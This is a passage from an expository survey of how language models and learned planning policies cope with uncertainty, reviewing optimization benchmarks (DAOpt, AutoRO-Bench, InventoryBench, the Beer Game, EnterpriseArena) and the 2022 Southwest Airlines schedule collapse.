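A language model that writes the optimization program can make more kinds of errors than a model that only forecasts. In *NLData2Opt*, Liu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) tested ten language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, on textbook problems rewritten to look more like office work. The numbers are in separate tables that also contain similar but irrelevant columns. In some versions, a needed value such as next month's demand is missing, and the model has to forecast it from at least seven past values before writing the program.

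If the program runs, its score is 1 minus the relative difference between its objective value and the reference value, with a minimum of zero. The highest average score of any language model on any version was 0.77. The language models lost points mainly because they failed to build the forecasts into the program correctly, for instance by using a quantity they had never defined. The forecasts themselves were often close.

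The scoring method discourages caution because the reference value is the optimum for a single set of exact parameters. In the two-drug example, the robust plan's profit of $8,295 would score 0.94 against the nominal plan's predicted $8,820. The nominal plan would score 1, although its average profit was lower when the agent content varied between its extremes. A language model that was given seven scattered demand figures and added a safety margin would also lose points.

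Overfitting can also affect the program itself. *FrontierOR* (2026) tests language models on writing algorithms for large planning problems and compares the results with those of programs that use the commercial solver Gurobi. With one attempt, the best language model scored 39 percent on a combined measure of quality and speed. Scores improved substantially when a system could repeatedly revise its program after seeing test results, but the gains did not always carry over to problem instances the system had not practised on.

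### DAOpt

Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *DAOpt*, tested plans on new data instead of comparing them with a reference answer. To build their dataset, OptU, they had a language model rewrite planning problems from earlier benchmarks so that some parameters vary, and people checked the results. In one problem, a company must decide how much to ship from each of five warehouses to each of seven stores. The planner receives past records of demand and shipping costs. A random generator produces these records and the new cases used to test the plan.

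Zhu and colleagues asked two language models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, for three kinds of formulation. The nominal one uses the average of the past records. The robust one protects against every value between the lowest and highest on record. The distributionally robust one uses a Wasserstein ball around the records. They either asked directly, asked the language model to reason step by step, or used their own system, DAOpt. In DAOpt, one language model identifies the uncertain quantities, another writes the program using a software library called RSOME, and a checker returns any error messages. RSOME derives robust counterparts automatically, so the language model only has to state the problem and the uncertainty set.

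The three metrics are the share of problems where the program ran and produced a valid solution, the share of new cases where that solution met all constraints, and the share of feasible new cases where the result was worse than predicted. Each cell below lists the figure for DeepSeek-V3 first, then GPT-4o.

| Method and formulation | Valid solution | All constraints met | Worse than predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
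| Direct, nominal | 36% / 11% | 27% / 27% | 47% / 73% |
| Direct, robust | 36% / 29% | 47% / 57% | 29% / 34% |
| Direct, distributionally robust | 39% / 42% | 41% / 33% | 22% / 40% |
| Step by step, nominal | 39% / 17% | 32% / 40% | 39% / 62% |
| Step by step, robust | 44% / 33% | 51% / 61% | 24% / 30% |
| Step by step, distributionally robust | 36% / 42% | 23% / 40% | 21% / 42% |
| DAOpt, robust | 33% / 36% | 63% / 68% | 10% / 8% |
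| DAOpt, distributionally robust | 31% / 31% | 71% / 80% | 10% / 1% |

Nominal plans from direct prompting met all constraints in only 27 percent of new cases, while DAOpt's distributionally robust plans did so in 71 and 80 percent. But these percentages leave out problems without a valid solution, and DAOpt solved less than a third of the problems with this formulation. Multiplying the first two columns gives the overall share of cases with a workable plan. For DeepSeek-V3, this share is about 22 percent both for distributionally robust DAOpt and for robust formulations with step-by-step prompting. For GPT-4o, it is 25 percent with DAOpt and 20 percent with step-by-step prompting. The plans DAOpt produced were much more reliable, but it hardly increased the overall share of cases with a workable plan.

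A low figure in the last column isn't necessarily good either. A robust formulation predicts the worst cost in its uncertainty set, so the real cost will rarely be higher, even if the plan is needlessly expensive.

Both language models were old by late 2026, and newer ones would probably produce more valid programs. Newer models are less likely to fix the failure of the nominal plans, because a correctly written nominal program gives the same plan whichever model writes it. A further test by Zhu and colleagues supports this. It used one inventory network, with 50 past records and 1,000 new cases. The nominal plan met all constraints in 2 percent of the new cases, and DAOpt's robust plan did so in 89 percent.

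A simple probability calculation gives figures close to both. Demand in this test exceeds its mean 44 percent of the time, so a plan that supplies exactly the mean for each of, say, seven independent demands meets them all with probability 0.56⁷, or about 2 percent. The robust plan covers the highest of 50 past values for each demand. A new value exceeds that maximum with probability 1/51, so the plan meets all seven demands with probability (50/51)⁷, or 87 percent.

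The nominal plan's average cost in this test was 414, compared with 1,131 for the robust plan, but the average includes only the cases in which a plan was feasible. That excludes 98 percent of the nominal plan's results, so its lower average isn't a saving.

Zhu and colleagues also found that, without the library, the language models often picked one scenario that looked bad and solved an ordinary problem for it instead of deriving a robust counterpart. Sometimes this is correct. In the two-drug problem, the lowest agent content is the worst case for every plan, so solving for that scenario gives the robust plan.

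The shortcut fails when the worst case depends on the plan. Suppose a factory needs 100 parts and can order from two suppliers at the same price. Either supplier, but not both, may deliver only half of its order. A planner who picks the scenario in which supplier A falls short will order all 100 parts from B, and if B falls short instead, only 50 arrive. The robust counterpart requires

0.5A + B ≥ 100 and A + 0.5B ≥ 100,

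and the cheapest solution is to order about 67 parts from each. The first plan is still a nominal plan, but for a pessimistic set of numbers. A manager who asked for a robust plan and received it might not notice the difference.

### Deriving robust counterparts

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this derivation on its own in *Automated Reformulation of Robust Optimization via Memory-Augmented Large Language Models*. In the main task of their benchmark, AutoRO-Bench, the language model receives a linear program in mathematical notation, with a box, budget or general polyhedral uncertainty set for each uncertain constraint or objective, and must write the robust counterpart. A stronger language model then turns the answer into code, and a solver runs it. The answer counts as correct if the optimal value matches the reference value from RSOME to within 0.0001.

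Chen and colleagues also built AutoREM, which gives the language model a written memory of lessons from past mistakes. When the model gets a practice problem wrong, a second language model proposes a change to the memory. The system then retests the first model on that problem and on up to four it solved earlier, and keeps the change only if the model gets them all right. After each round of practice, the system checks the memory on 64 further problems and restores the best earlier version if accuracy has dropped. The finished memory had only eight entries.

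The table shows accuracy for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, averaged over three runs.

| Method | 64 random problems, 2–5 variables | 32 hard problems | 32 larger problems, 6–7 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 87.5% | 70.8% | 76.0% |
| Maximum reasoning effort | 90.6% | 83.3% | 77.1% |
| Instructions written by experts | 92.7% | 83.3% | 79.2% |
| AutoREM's memory | 97.4% | 94.8% | 85.4% |

The researchers designed the hard problems around mistakes that the language model tended to make, which partly explains its low score on them. On the random problems, the same memory raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 90.6 to 96.9 percent and Qwen3.6-Plus's from 81.2 to 88.5 percent. It also raised accuracy from 76.0 to 89.6 percent when the same uncertain quantities affected several constraints. That case matters in practice because margins that assume independent errors can fail when the errors share a cause.

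These scores are far better than DAOpt's, but the tasks are easier. Chen and colleagues supply the uncertainty set, and the main task involves at most seven variables, compared with 1,000 in PILOT4. Accuracy fell when the problems grew from at most five variables to six or seven. A company may be safer having the language model call a library such as RSOME than having it derive the robust counterpart itself, since the benchmark's reference answers come from that library.

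A matching optimal value doesn't prove that a formulation is correct. A mistake in a constraint with slack leaves the optimal value unchanged and may cause trouble only when new data make that constraint binding.

AutoRO-Bench also includes 32 applied problems in ordinary prose, which three operations research experts checked. The set uses 16 problems from existing benchmarks, each appearing twice with a different description of the uncertainty. AutoREM solved 81.3 percent and the best competing system 75.0 percent, a difference of about two problems. All 32 descriptions specify which parameters are uncertain and require the plan to be robust.

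Stochastic programs add another difficulty, because the language model has to work out which decisions can wait. *Large Language Model-Based Automatic Formulation for Stochastic Optimization Models* (Talebi, 2025) tested versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 18 problems with chance constraints or two stages of decisions. In ten runs on two of the two-stage problems, the language models usually got the objective right, but almost none of their constraints matched the reference, and overall accuracy stayed close to zero. These language models are now mainly of historical interest, but the pattern is still worth checking for in newer ones, because a program with the right objective and the wrong constraints can look convincing and give a plan that nobody can carry out.

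### Several candidate models instead of one

A single generated program may be wrong, so a planner can ask for several. *Generating Robust Portfolios of Optimization Models using Large Language Models* (Straitouri, Kim and Tambe, 2026) uses one language model first to write many candidate programs and then to rank them. The portfolio takes candidates from the top of the ranking until they account for at least 1 − α of the candidates' total generation probability under the language model.

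The portfolio offers some protection if the language model is reliable in only one of these roles. Suppose the portfolio contains k candidates. If the model's ranking agrees with a human expert's, the portfolio contains exactly the expert's top k. If the ranking is useless but the model is more likely to generate programs the expert ranks higher, the expert's top k are also the k most probable candidates. Their total probability is then at least as high as the portfolio's, which is at least 1 − α. The two sets must therefore share candidates with a total probability of at least 1 − 2α, so if α is below one half, the portfolio contains at least one of the expert's top k.

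This guarantee is modest, because a person still has to recognise the good candidate. In a test on 25 problems with 50 candidates each, the worst program in a portfolio of two to eight scored higher than the worst program in a random selection of the same size. Another language model, GPT-5.4, assigned the scores and was given the reference solution.

"Robust" in the title means robust to the language model's mistakes, not to perturbations. If all 50 candidates treat forecast demand as exact, so will every program in the portfolio. Solving several candidates and comparing their plans could expose a missing constraint, but it wouldn't reveal an assumption they all share.

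### Requests that do not mention uncertainty

A manager who asks for a delivery plan may not think to say that demand varies. None of the experiments above measures how often a language model would raise this unprompted. OptU's descriptions mention fluctuating demand, Zhu and colleagues specified the type of formulation, and AutoRO-Bench states the uncertainty outright. NLData2Opt comes closer to measuring it, because it supplies a history and requires a forecast, but any margin the model adds only lowers the model's score.

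Researchers could use OptU for a direct test. They would remove every mention of variation from the descriptions but leave the past records in the data, let the language model choose the formulation, and measure how often the plan holds in new cases. Comparing the results with those for the original descriptions would show how much they depend on the user's wording.

In *YUKTI* (2026), a language model extracts the coefficients from a description, and the system treats them as uncertain. It samples different values for them and looks for trade-offs between objectives that hold up across the samples.

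The inventory assistant in *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (Duan, Hu and Jiang, 2026) questions the user to fill in a table of 12 items, including the demand distribution, the delivery time and the user's tolerance for risk. Once the table is complete and consistent, a conventional algorithm computes the ordering policy. In tests where a language model trained on real conversations played the shop owner, inventory costs were 32.1 percent lower than when GPT-4o handled both the conversation and the ordering.

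The questions alone probably don't explain the saving. When Duan and colleagues gave GPT-4o the true parameters, its results did not improve significantly, so its main weakness was calculating the orders.

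## Experiments in which AI makes the decisions itself

Duan and colleagues left the ordering to a conventional algorithm. When an AI chooses the actions itself, there may be no list of nominal parameters to inspect or perturb. Researchers instead change the conditions or repeat the same task, and compare what the AI does.

### Policies that fit their simulator

Engineers usually train a policy by reinforcement learning, which tries out actions in a simulator and makes the ones that lead to high scores more likely. Training therefore picks the policy with the best simulated score. That score will tend to be too high, by the argument behind the optimizer's curse, even if the simulator is unbiased for every policy fixed in advance. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) calls the result simulator exploitation and proposes training the simulator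 in a game against a player that looks for the policy whose simulated and real scores differ most. The simulator then improves where errors would do the most damage.

In an extreme example, *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) trained a robot's walking policies in neural-network simulators learned from 10,000 rows of recorded data. At most one in 512 episodes in these simulators ended in a fall, but the policies fell in all 80 episodes governed by physics instead. The simulators were accurate on recordings not used to train them, but none of the recordings included a fall, so the networks had no examples of what leads to one. Sales records from years without a supplier failure would leave the same kind of gap in a simulator for ordering policies.

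A factory simulator may model the machines accurately but misrepresent how information reaches the policy that controls them. A dispatching policy decides which job an idle machine should do next, and in training it usually has complete, current data about the factory. Real data arrive late and from several systems, so a job can look ready when a quality hold has already blocked it. Hoss and Klarmann (2026), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap*, note that industrial use of learned dispatching remains limited. They argue that training on random breakdowns and varying processing times doesn't solve the problem of late data, since the policy still learns with up-to-date information. They propose recording whether an obstacle such as a quality hold was visible to the policy when it chose a job, so that a factory can tell whether the policy or the data was at fault.

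### Routing networks on unfamiliar problems

Routing is easier to study because researchers can measure how much longer a route is than a very good one. A typical neural routing solver is trained on problems with customers scattered evenly over a square, and it builds a route one customer at a time.

Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, searched for small changes that make neural solvers fail. To be sure an answer was wrong, they needed changes that left the correct answer easy to compute. In the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of places, they added a new place Z. Visiting Z between P and Q lengthens a route by

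d(P, Z) + d(Z, Q) − d(P, Q).

Suppose P and Q are neighbours on the old best route, and the detour through Z is shorter between them than between any other two places. Then the new best route is the old one with Z inserted between P and Q. If we remove Z from any route through it, the remaining route is at least as long as the old best route, and the removed detour is at least as long as the one between P and Q.

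Adding five carefully chosen places to route-planning problems with 20 places made one network's routes more than 2 percent longer than the optimum. NeuroSAT, a network that predicts whether a logical formula can be made true, was less robust. When Geisler and colleagues changed a deliberately chosen 0.2 percent of the terms in formulas that could be made true, NeuroSAT misclassified more than half of them. Random changes of the same size made almost no difference, so a user is unlikely to encounter these failures by chance. Extra training on altered formulas raised accuracy against deliberate changes only from 50 to 54 percent.

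In *Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) extended the attacks to solvers that balance several goals, such as cost and time. On hard problems, these solvers' solutions were up to about 7 percent worse than those from conventional solvers. Training the networks on such problems made them more robust.

Losses of this size also occur without an attacker. *MixRoute* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested solvers on 179 kinds of problem that differ from the training data in customer locations, order sizes, truck capacity or delivery windows. The table shows how much longer the networks' delivery routes were than those of LKH3, a conventional heuristic. A negative figure means the network's routes were shorter.

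| Test problems | POMO | MixRoute |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | −0.93% | −1.03% |
| Customers in clusters | 3.25% | 1.82% |
| Customers in a ring | 7.11% | −0.87% |
| Customers in stripes | 8.30% | 1.13% |
| Different truck capacities | 8.34% | 3.36% |

POMO, a widely used network for routing problems, beat the LKH3 solver on familiar problems but lost to it by more than 8 percent on some unfamiliar ones. MixRoute changes only one part of POMO, blending three ways of rescaling the numbers inside the network. Both networks train only on evenly scattered customers, and the change removed most of the deficit, so much of POMO's weakness came from its design rather than its narrow training data. MixRoute still did worse than POMO when the length of the delivery windows changed, with routes 12.55 percent longer than a conventional solver's, compared with 7.73 percent for POMO. On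 CVRPLIB, a public collection of realistic routing problems with up to 1,000 places, the average gap to the best known solutions fell from 11.80 percent with POMO to 7.94 percent with MixRoute.

The networks receive correct data about each problem they solve, so wrong nominal parameters can't explain these losses. The networks have instead overfitted to the kind of problem they saw in training, and this fit is sometimes useful. *On Distributional Dependent Performance of Classical and Neural Routing Solvers* (Thyssens, Sentanoe and colleagues, 2025) describes networks trained on problems drawn from one fixed set of customers, like those of a delivery company with regular clients. On new problems from the same set, the networks came closer to the best conventional heuristics and in some cases beat them. Thyssens and colleagues argue that a network of a given size has to trade generality for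 fit. That may be a good trade for a company as long as its customers stay the same, but it may stop being one if the company expands into another town.

### The Beer Game

General-purpose language models usually haven't been trained on the particular task, so they can't overfit to its simulator. They have a different weakness, which *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* measures with the Beer Game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s. A retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory form a supply chain. Every week, the first three order from the next stage up and the factory decides how much to produce. Shipments typically take two weeks. Only the retailer sees what customers buy. Each stage pays for the stock it holds and for orders it can't fill yet. In the standard game, customers buy 4 units a week for four weeks and 8 a week after that.

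This small change is enough to cause swings in orders that grow from one stage of the chain to the next, which researchers call the bullwhip effect. Players who run short tend to order too much because they forget about the beer already on its way. The player at the next stage mistakes the surge in orders for real demand and orders even more.

The researchers gave each role to a separate agent using the same language model and ran the 25-week game 30 times with identical demand and instructions.

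| Model | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 games | Standard deviation as share of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |

On average, Qwen-3 4B's costs were 77 percent lower than those of student teams, and GPT-5 mini's were 33 percent lower. But GPT-5 mini's worst game cost more than twice its average, and a company that lets the model place its orders gets the result of one game, not the average of 30. The next game also has a 1 in 31 chance of being worse than all 30.

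The researchers call the growth of this variation agent bullwhip. For each week t and stage k, they compute the variance of the order across the repeated games and compare it with that of the stage one step closer to the customer:

Ψₖ(t) = (variance of stage k's order in week t) / (variance of stage k − 1's order in week t).

If the ratio is above 1, the differences between games grow along the chain. Suppose that in week 15 the standard deviation across games is 2 units for the retailer's order and 6 units for the wholesaler's. The variances are then 4 and 36, so the ratio is 9. The ordinary bullwhip effect is measured from variances across the weeks of a single game, so it can be large even if every game is identical.

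With Qwen-3 4B, the variation grew both along the chain and from week to week. It also appeared when customers bought exactly 4 units every week, which rules out changing demand as the cause.

### Why voting failed and what helped

A common way to reduce randomness in a language model's answers is to ask the same question many times and use the most frequent answer. The researchers tried this with 10 and with 100 answers for every order, and the games still differed widely. They attribute this to the model's lack of a sound ordering policy. It overreacts to backlogs and neglects goods in transit, and more answers only repeat these mistakes.

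That explains why the orders stay bad, but if the model made the same mistake every time, the games would be identical. Some randomness must therefore remain after the vote. This happens easily when two orders are almost equally likely. If the model answers 8 units 52 percent of the time and 20 units 48 percent of the time, 20 still wins a vote of 100 answers in about a third of cases. If the orders in two games differ by 12 units one week, the stocks differ the next week, so the agents receive different information and their orders can move further apart.

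Two other measures worked better. One was capping the agents' total spending at twice total customer demand. The other was reinforcement learning on simulated games, with lower costs as the reward. The table shows the results for Qwen-3 4B.

| Measure | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 games | Standard deviation as share of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Spending limit | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
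| Reinforcement learning | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

The spending limit requires no training, but somebody has to choose it. The researchers knew total demand in advance, whereas a company would have to forecast it, so the limit reintroduces a nominal parameter. If demand tripled, the limit would block orders needed to meet it. The benefit also varies by model. In another test, with a fixed budget for each agent, costs fell by 41 percent for Llama 4 Maverick and 25 percent for GPT-5 mini, but by only 3 percent for Qwen-3 4B.

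Reinforcement learning worked only when the four roles trained one shared model on data from the whole chain. When the researchers trained a separate model for each role on that role's own costs, the system did worse than with no training. They trained the successful version on random demand with averages between 5 and 20 units a week and tested it on the standard jump from 4 to 8, so it had not simply memorized the test. Still, testing one demand pattern can't show what the policy would do in other conditions, such as when a supplier stops delivering.

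### A fixed rule against a language model

InventoryBench, the set of 1,320 problems in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, does include such disruptions. In 720 of the problems, demand is artificial, with jumps, trends, seasonal cycles and other patterns. The other 600 use sales records of 200 products from the fashion retailer H&M. Orders arrive immediately in a third of the problems and take four periods in another third. In the rest, each order is equally likely to take one, two or three periods or to never arrive.

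The fixed rule estimates the average and spread of demand from all past data and calculates a target stock level. It then orders the difference between the target and what is already in stock or in transit, up to a cap. The score is the profit divided by what the seller would earn by meeting all demand without ever holding leftover stock, and losses count as zero. These are the scores with the language model Gemini 3 Flash:

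| Problems | Rule alone | Model alone | Model advised by rule | Rule with model's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,320 | 0.445 | 0.494 | 0.538 | 0.501 |
| Unpredictable delivery | 0.154 | 0.353 | 0.385 | 0.218 |
| Steady random demand* | 0.802 | 0.653 | 0.771 | 0.780 |
| Upward trend* | 0.626 | 0.749 | 0.761 | 0.791 |
| H&M sales* | 0.486 | 0.488 | 0.525 | 0.537 |

*Without the problems with unpredictable delivery.

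The model's lead over the rule comes entirely from the problems with unpredictable delivery. On the other two thirds of the problems, the rule averages about 0.59 and the model about 0.565. The rule does badly when orders go missing because it can't detect the loss. A lost order of 100 units still counts as stock in transit, so every later order is 100 units too small. After a few losses, the rule may stop ordering altogether. The language model can detect that an order is overdue and stop counting it. A programmer could add that step to the rule in a few lines, but would have to think of it beforehand.

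The rule also adapts slowly to trends. If demand starts at 100 and rises by 2 units each period, it reaches 160 after 30 periods, but the average of the past data is only 129. A language model can detect the trend and extrapolate from it. But after a sudden upward jump in demand, the model alone scored 0.703 and the rule 0.774. When demand was steady, the model scored 0.15 less than the rule, partly because it sometimes treated noise as a change.

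The language model was also poor at adjusting its safety margin to costs, keeping almost the same margin whatever a shortage cost. The rule had stock left over in 47 percent of periods when a lost sale cost the same as holding a unit for one period, and in 60 percent when it cost 19 times as much. The language model had stock left over in 74 and 76 percent of periods, respectively. In the newsvendor example, by contrast, reducing the cost of a shortage from 9 to 1 lowered the best order from 125.6 units to 100. The combinations may have done best because the language model detects changes and the rule does the arithmetic.

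The researchers then tested whether people could improve on the automated systems. In a preregistered classroom experiment, 69 participants worked on up to three problems based on real sales data, with a different kind of help for each.

| Who decides | Score |
|---|---|
| Rule alone | 0.376 |
| Person, advised by the rule | 0.466 |
| Language model, advised by the rule | 0.482 |
| Language model, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
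| Person, advised by the language model and the rule | 0.534 |

People did best when they made each decision themselves after reading the model's recommendation and reasons. Giving the language model occasional guidance was no better than letting it work alone. Some of the benefit came from people stepping in when the model failed to detect a lost order. The researchers estimate that, depending on the problem, at least 30 to 60 percent of participants did better with the AI's advice than either they or the AI would have done alone. The study covered only three problems, so the size of these effects in other settings is uncertain.

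### Preparing for a downturn

When responding to a change takes months, a system has to prepare in advance rather than wait until it notices the change. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models do this. In its benchmark, EnterpriseArena, an agent manages the finances of a simulated consumer lender for 132 months. The company starts with $15 million in cash, and the run ends with a score of zero if cash falls below zero.

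Each month the agent can either reconcile the accounts to get an accurate picture of the company, ask investors or lenders for money, or do nothing. A request for money may fail, and if it succeeds, the money takes one to six months to arrive. The economy follows historical data, with the dates removed so that a model can't recognise a particular crisis. Most failures happened between months 40 and 60, when conditions worsened.

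| Decision-maker | Runs that survived | Average money raised | Months without action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two finance professionals | 100% | $207.1 million | 2.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | $92.4 million | 58.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 50% | $61.9 million | 82.9% |
| GLM-5 | 20% | $73.0 million | 82.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | $31.3 million | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20% | $25.9 million | 94.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | $1.7 million | 99.1% |

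Of the other five models, one survived in 20 percent of its runs and four never did. (Han and colleagues put overall survival at 16 percent. The eleven rates in their table average 19 percent, or 16 percent without Gemini-3.1-Pro.)

The professionals built up cash early, while money was easy to raise, and their reserve peaked above $150 million. Among the language models, only Qwen3.5-9B built a comparable reserve. The five models that never survived raised between nothing and $11.4 million on average. Their cash grew at first, to average peaks of about $39 million to $45 million, because the business did well in good conditions. This early growth may have made a reserve look unnecessary. The totals raised exaggerate the difference somewhat, since a company that survives longer has more time to raise money.

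An agent that waits for bad news before raising money may be too late, because investors are less willing to invest in a downturn and even a successful request can take half a year to pay out. The shop that had ordered too much for its storeroom was similarly unable to undo its decision later.

The failures did not all have the same cause. GPT-5.4 examined the company in the first month and then did almost nothing until the cash ran out, so it arguably had no plan. Qwen3.5-397B did have a plan, and its approach was close to following a nominal one. It formed an optimistic view at the start without checking the company's records, ran forecast after forecast, and put off raising money until the cash was nearly gone. The forecasting tool works from assumptions that the agent supplies, so running it again couldn't reveal that they were wrong.

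The ranking of the models is much less certain than their general weakness. Most models had five runs, so an 80 percent survival rate means four survivals and 20 percent means one. If two equally good models survived five of their ten runs between them, the split would be four to one or more uneven about 20 percent of the time. (Gemini-3.1-Pro's 50 percent can't come from five runs, and the spread of its scores is consistent with two runs.) The comparison with people also needs caution. Two experts with the same stated years of experience as the two professionals had checked complete simulated histories for consistency. If they were the same people, the professionals may have known that a downturn was coming.

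### Instability and overfitting

Instability and overfitting can occur separately. The InventoryBench rule always places the same orders given the same data, so it has no agent bullwhip, but it is overfitted and fails when orders go missing. An agent whose orders vary randomly around the right quantity is unstable but not overfitted.

The Beer Game study held demand fixed and repeated the game, so its cost figures for untrained models measure only instability, not how much worse the agents would do if demand or delivery times differed from what the instructions led them to assume. InventoryBench varies the conditions, but its average over many problems doesn't show how much a model's orders would vary if it faced the same problem again.

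In EnterpriseArena, both the random fluctuations in the company's business and the randomness in the language model's answers change from run to run. When a model survives one run in five, it may have made better decisions in that run or just had better luck. Running the model several times on the same business fluctuations would separate these explanations.

None of the three studies perturbs a list of nominal parameters, as DAOpt's tests did. InventoryBench comes closest, because it gives the planner an expected delivery time that turns out to be wrong when delivery is unpredictable. On those problems, the rule scores about 0.44 lower than on the others, and the language model about 0.21 lower. Some loss is unavoidable, since any planner would do worse if a quarter of its orders disappeared. But the rule loses over 0.2 more than the language model, which is a rough measure of the harm done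 by treating the promised delivery as certain.

The distinction matters for choosing a remedy. A spending limit can prevent an erratic order, but it won't make an agent raise money before a downturn. A larger safety margin protects against late deliveries, but an agent that orders 8 units in one run and 20 in the next may not maintain that margin.

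## What records of deployed planning systems show

An airline can't repeat a particular storm the way the Beer Game researchers could run the same game 30 times. In a real failure, several things also go wrong together, and the people who explain it afterwards usually have something at stake. Even so, the collapse of Southwest Airlines' schedule in December 2022 and the end of Zillow's home-buying business in 2021 left unusually full public records.

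### A storm worse than the forecast

Andrew Watterson (2023), Southwest's chief operating officer, described the airline's plan for Winter Storm Elliott to the US Senate in *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*. Southwest cancelled some flights in advance to reduce traffic to an hourly rate it knew it could handle in bad weather. That rate depended on a forecast, but the cold, wind and ice were worse than forecast. Southwest had too little deicing equipment, and the cold affected the hydraulics of the jet bridges and the fuel in ground vehicles. The airline cancelled almost every flight at Denver, its largest airport, from the evening of December 21 to the morning of December 23. It did the same at Chicago Midway, its second largest, from midday on December 22 to the end of December 23.

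Denver and Midway are also bases where 25 percent of Southwest's flight crews start and finish work. Crews generally work three-day series of flights across the country, so a crew stuck in Denver on its first day left its later flights without pilots, including flights between cities with good weather. The storm blocked a quarter of the crews at once, and reserve crews at the other bases could cover only some of the gaps.

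The recovery then failed too, because Southwest was cancelling flights shortly before departure, faster than its schedulers could update the crew records. The crew software needed those records to reassign anyone, so it could not propose solutions for flights without crews. Hoss and Klarmann describe a similar problem in factories, where a dispatching policy acts on outdated data.

On December 26, Southwest stopped trying to repair its schedule piece by piece. According to its own review (Southwest Airlines, 2023), the airline cut its schedule from a holiday peak of about 4,000 flights a day to about 1,500 for three days, moved crews and aircraft into position, and resumed normal operations on December 30. The cut accounts for up to 7,500 cancellations. Casey Murray (2023), president of the pilots' union, testified at the same Senate hearing that the total was 16,700. So nearly half of the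 cancellations may have come from the schedule cut rather than directly from the weather.

The disruption stranded more than two million passengers. FlightGlobal put its cost at $800 million and Southwest's loss for the quarter at $220 million.

The $140 million penalty, the best-known figure in the case, is weak evidence about the planning. The violations in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Order 2023-12-11* (2023) concern an overwhelmed call center, late flight notifications and late or improper refunds. The department had also been investigating whether Southwest's schedule was unrealistic, which would have been illegal, but it closed that investigation as part of the settlement without making a finding. Southwest denied breaking any rules.

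Southwest had to pay $35 million of its $140 million penalty in cash. The Department of Transportation credited the airline with $33 million for frequent-flyer points it had already given to passengers and $72 million for promising future vouchers. The department later waived the last $11 million of the cash payment.

### Schedule, software or staffing

The first evidence for blaming a tight schedule is Southwest's growth. *Disruption and recovery of the US domestic airline networks* (2022) compared 16 airlines from January 2019 to December 2021 and found that only Southwest had expanded its network. Murray said that the airline had added 18 cities in 16 months and that the union had warned managers in June 2021 that they had no margin for error. Southwest's chief executive, Bob Jordan, conceded in November 2022 that its growth had "got ahead of the tools that we have".

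Watterson defended the schedule. Before the storm, Southwest had completed 99.1 percent of its flights that quarter, and 80.0 percent had been on time. In January 2023, with about as many flights as before, it ranked third for punctuality among the ten largest US airlines.

Good results on ordinary days are weak evidence of slack, because a schedule with no slack also runs well when little goes wrong. The January figure is somewhat better evidence, since Denver had several snowstorms that month. But Watterson mentions no simultaneous shutdown at Midway, and the loss of both bases overwhelmed the crew schedule.

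Murray put more weight on the software. One program, the Baker, reroutes aircraft and passengers after a disruption but doesn't effectively account for crews. A separate tool, SkySolver, then looks for crews, solving for pilots and flight attendants independently. The Baker could therefore produce a plan that worked for the aircraft but that no available crew could fly. Its model lacked a crew constraint, so the failure differs from the simple case in which a nominal plan breaks because its parameters are slightly off.

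Murray acknowledged that other airlines used SkySolver during the same storm without trouble. According to Southwest's review, the vendor later wrote an upgrade for Southwest and other airlines that helps clear a backlog of broken crew schedules. These facts are compatible if the old version couldn't handle a large backlog and only Southwest had one. In that case, the software's weakness made the crisis much longer, but something else must have caused the backlog.

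A shortage of pilots is the least convincing explanation, although an internal memo on December 23 had blamed sick calls, fatigue and low participation in overtime. Murray's figures show that 1,000 to 2,500 pilots a day were travelling as passengers to their next assignment, and that very few of the cancelled flights lacked both a captain and a first officer when Southwest cancelled them. The company also says it was fully staffed. The union and management had every reason to disagree about this, so their agreement is some evidence against a pilot shortage. Other groups may well have been short of people. Murray said Southwest had no extra schedulers on reserve, and the company's review mentions the difficulty of rotating ground staff in extreme cold.

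An independent reconstruction suggests that aircraft shortages contributed to the disruption, along with crew problems. In *Rare event modeling with self-regularized normalizing flows*, Dawson, Li and colleagues (2025) used public departure and arrival times to infer quantities that Southwest doesn't publish, such as how many aircraft started the day at each airport. They found no unusual shortage on the first day of the disruption, but shortages grew at Las Vegas, Phoenix and Dallas over the next three days. Las Vegas and Phoenix had no severe weather, but nearly half of the aircraft bound for them pass through Denver or Midway.

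This explains how a local problem could spread, though it rests on little data. The four-airport version of the model was trained on nine ordinary days and four disrupted ones. Its hidden variables cover travel times, runway delays and overnight aircraft reserves but not crews, so it may attribute some delays caused by missing crews to missing aircraft. Dawson and colleagues also say their method can't estimate how likely such a failure is.

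The evidence for a failure of recourse is stronger than the evidence for a failure of the original schedule. Southwest planned for the storm using a forecast that proved too mild, but other airlines faced the same weather and, FlightGlobal reports, recovered quickly. Southwest had also suffered a similar but smaller failure 14 months earlier, in October 2021. According to Murray, thunderstorms in Florida left it unable to manage its crews, and it cancelled over 2,200 flights at a cost of $75 million. Both facts make it hard to blame the December collapse on the exceptional storm alone.

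Nobody can say how much a looser schedule would have helped. With more spare time between flights, the schedulers might have kept up with the cancellations or fallen behind a day later. The other airlines are the closest comparison group, but they had different route networks, crew bases and procedures.

### Better rankings after the repairs

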